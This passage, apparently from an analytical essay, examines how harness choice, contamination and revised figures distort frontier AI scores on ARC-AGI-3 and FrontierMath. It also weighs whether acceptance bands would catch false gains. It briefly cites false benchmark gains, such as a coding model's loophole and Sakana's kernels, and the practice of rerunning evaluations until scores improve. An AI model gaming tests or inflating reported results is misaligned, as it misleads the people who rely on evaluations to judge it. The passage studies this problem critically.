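Some very large gains have held up better. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, introduced unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. An agent has to explore each game, work out the goal and reach it efficiently. People can solve all of them, but every leading AI model scored below 1% when the benchmark appeared in March, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

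By the end of July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for it, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize ran both tests itself on games it does not publish.

The two tests used different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games. The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface, and the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The other, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. The table shows some results at different levels of reasoning effort.

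| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Choosing the best effort level changed the score little with the Provider Adapter but a lot with the standard harness. The gap between the harnesses was even larger. The Next Web notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the standard harness. The gain in that comparison is 92 points, but it was 55 on the same harness. The other 37 points came from changing the test conditions.

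The higher score is not necessarily gamed. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general features that any customer can use, but rules out harnesses that are designed for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. Without such a rule, the score could mostly reflect the harness author's work. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 scored below 1% at the benchmark's launch but reached 97.1% on a familiar game with a handmade harness.

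Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims a near-perfect score for Claude Opus 5 using the Strands harness. If that result is right, a score near 100% no longer distinguishes Astra from an older model, but scores from the standard harness still do.

*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI examined the harness because it was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low score, given the model's success at difficult mathematics and a long video game. OpenAI found that retaining the model's reasoning and compressing long conversations tripled the score. The lower limit of an acceptance band serves the same purpose, prompting an investigation when a score is unexpectedly low.

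There is good evidence that the gain on the standard harness was real. All models faced the same conditions, and ARC Prize publishes replays, which can show whether a model explored a game before solving it. With the Provider Adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This is weaker evidence than the replays, because a model that had seen the games before would play efficiently too.

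A broader test showed no such jump. The Next Web reports that Astra scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced. The unchanged average suggests that nobody should treat the gain on ARC-AGI-3 as a measure of general progress. It does not contradict that gain, because different tests within the index moved in opposite directions. Artificial Analysis released a harder version of the index the next day, partly to prevent gaming.

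### What an acceptance band would have done

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, all the leading models scored below 1%. An acceptance band based on those results, even with a generous upper limit of 5%, would have flagged every important later advance for review: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. If their scores on the standard harness were genuine, all three flags would have been false positives.

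Updating the band would have helped, but whether it accepted Astra's 62.7% would depend on the scale. In percentage points, Astra's gain of 32.5 over Claude Opus 5 was slightly larger than any earlier step in the record. In odds (the score divided by its distance from 100%), the record had risen more than fortyfold between March and July but only about fourfold between July and September, so a band based on odds would have accepted Astra's score. A company should choose the scale in advance so that it can't pick one later to make a result look ordinary or extraordinary.

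On FrontierMath, the choice of earlier model matters just as much. GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the Tier 4 problems in a single run in late 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims 98% for Astra on the corrected set. That is 85 points above GPT-5 Pro, although the correction accounts for some of the gain. But Claude Fable 5 had already reached 88%, so Astra improved on the best existing score by only about 10 points. A limit on gains over a company's own earlier models would have flagged Astra, while a limit on gains over the best score from any company might not have.

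The held-out problems are more informative than either limit. Vellum gives Astra's exact score as 97.6%, which means it failed only about one problem. If the score covers both groups of problems and Epoch AI kept roughly the same division after the correction, Astra solved more than nine in ten of the problems OpenAI had not seen. In that case, OpenAI's access to the other problems could not explain the result.

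The false gains described above were much smaller than these apparently real ones. IQuest-Coder's score fell by 5 points when the loophole was closed, and the worst falls on GSM1k were about 8 points. An upper limit would have missed most of these false gains and flagged the real advances. Larger false gains occur, as Sakana's kernels showed, but rapid progress makes a band based on old AI scores prone to both kinds of error.

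A band also needs stable figures. The Next Web reports that OpenAI changed five numbers in its Astra announcement after publishing it. The FrontierMath score it gave for a rival, Claude Fable 5.1, fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%. Astra's apparent lead went from 10 points to 20 and then to 15, though its own score had not changed. ARC Prize's table still gives 62.7% for the standard harness, although Chollet put the figure at 66% in a post.

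OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluation scores vary by a few points with the model version, the harness and the run. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were more critical and described the practice of repeating evaluations under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI considered late changes routine, but suggested that companies explain what changed whenever they revise a published score.
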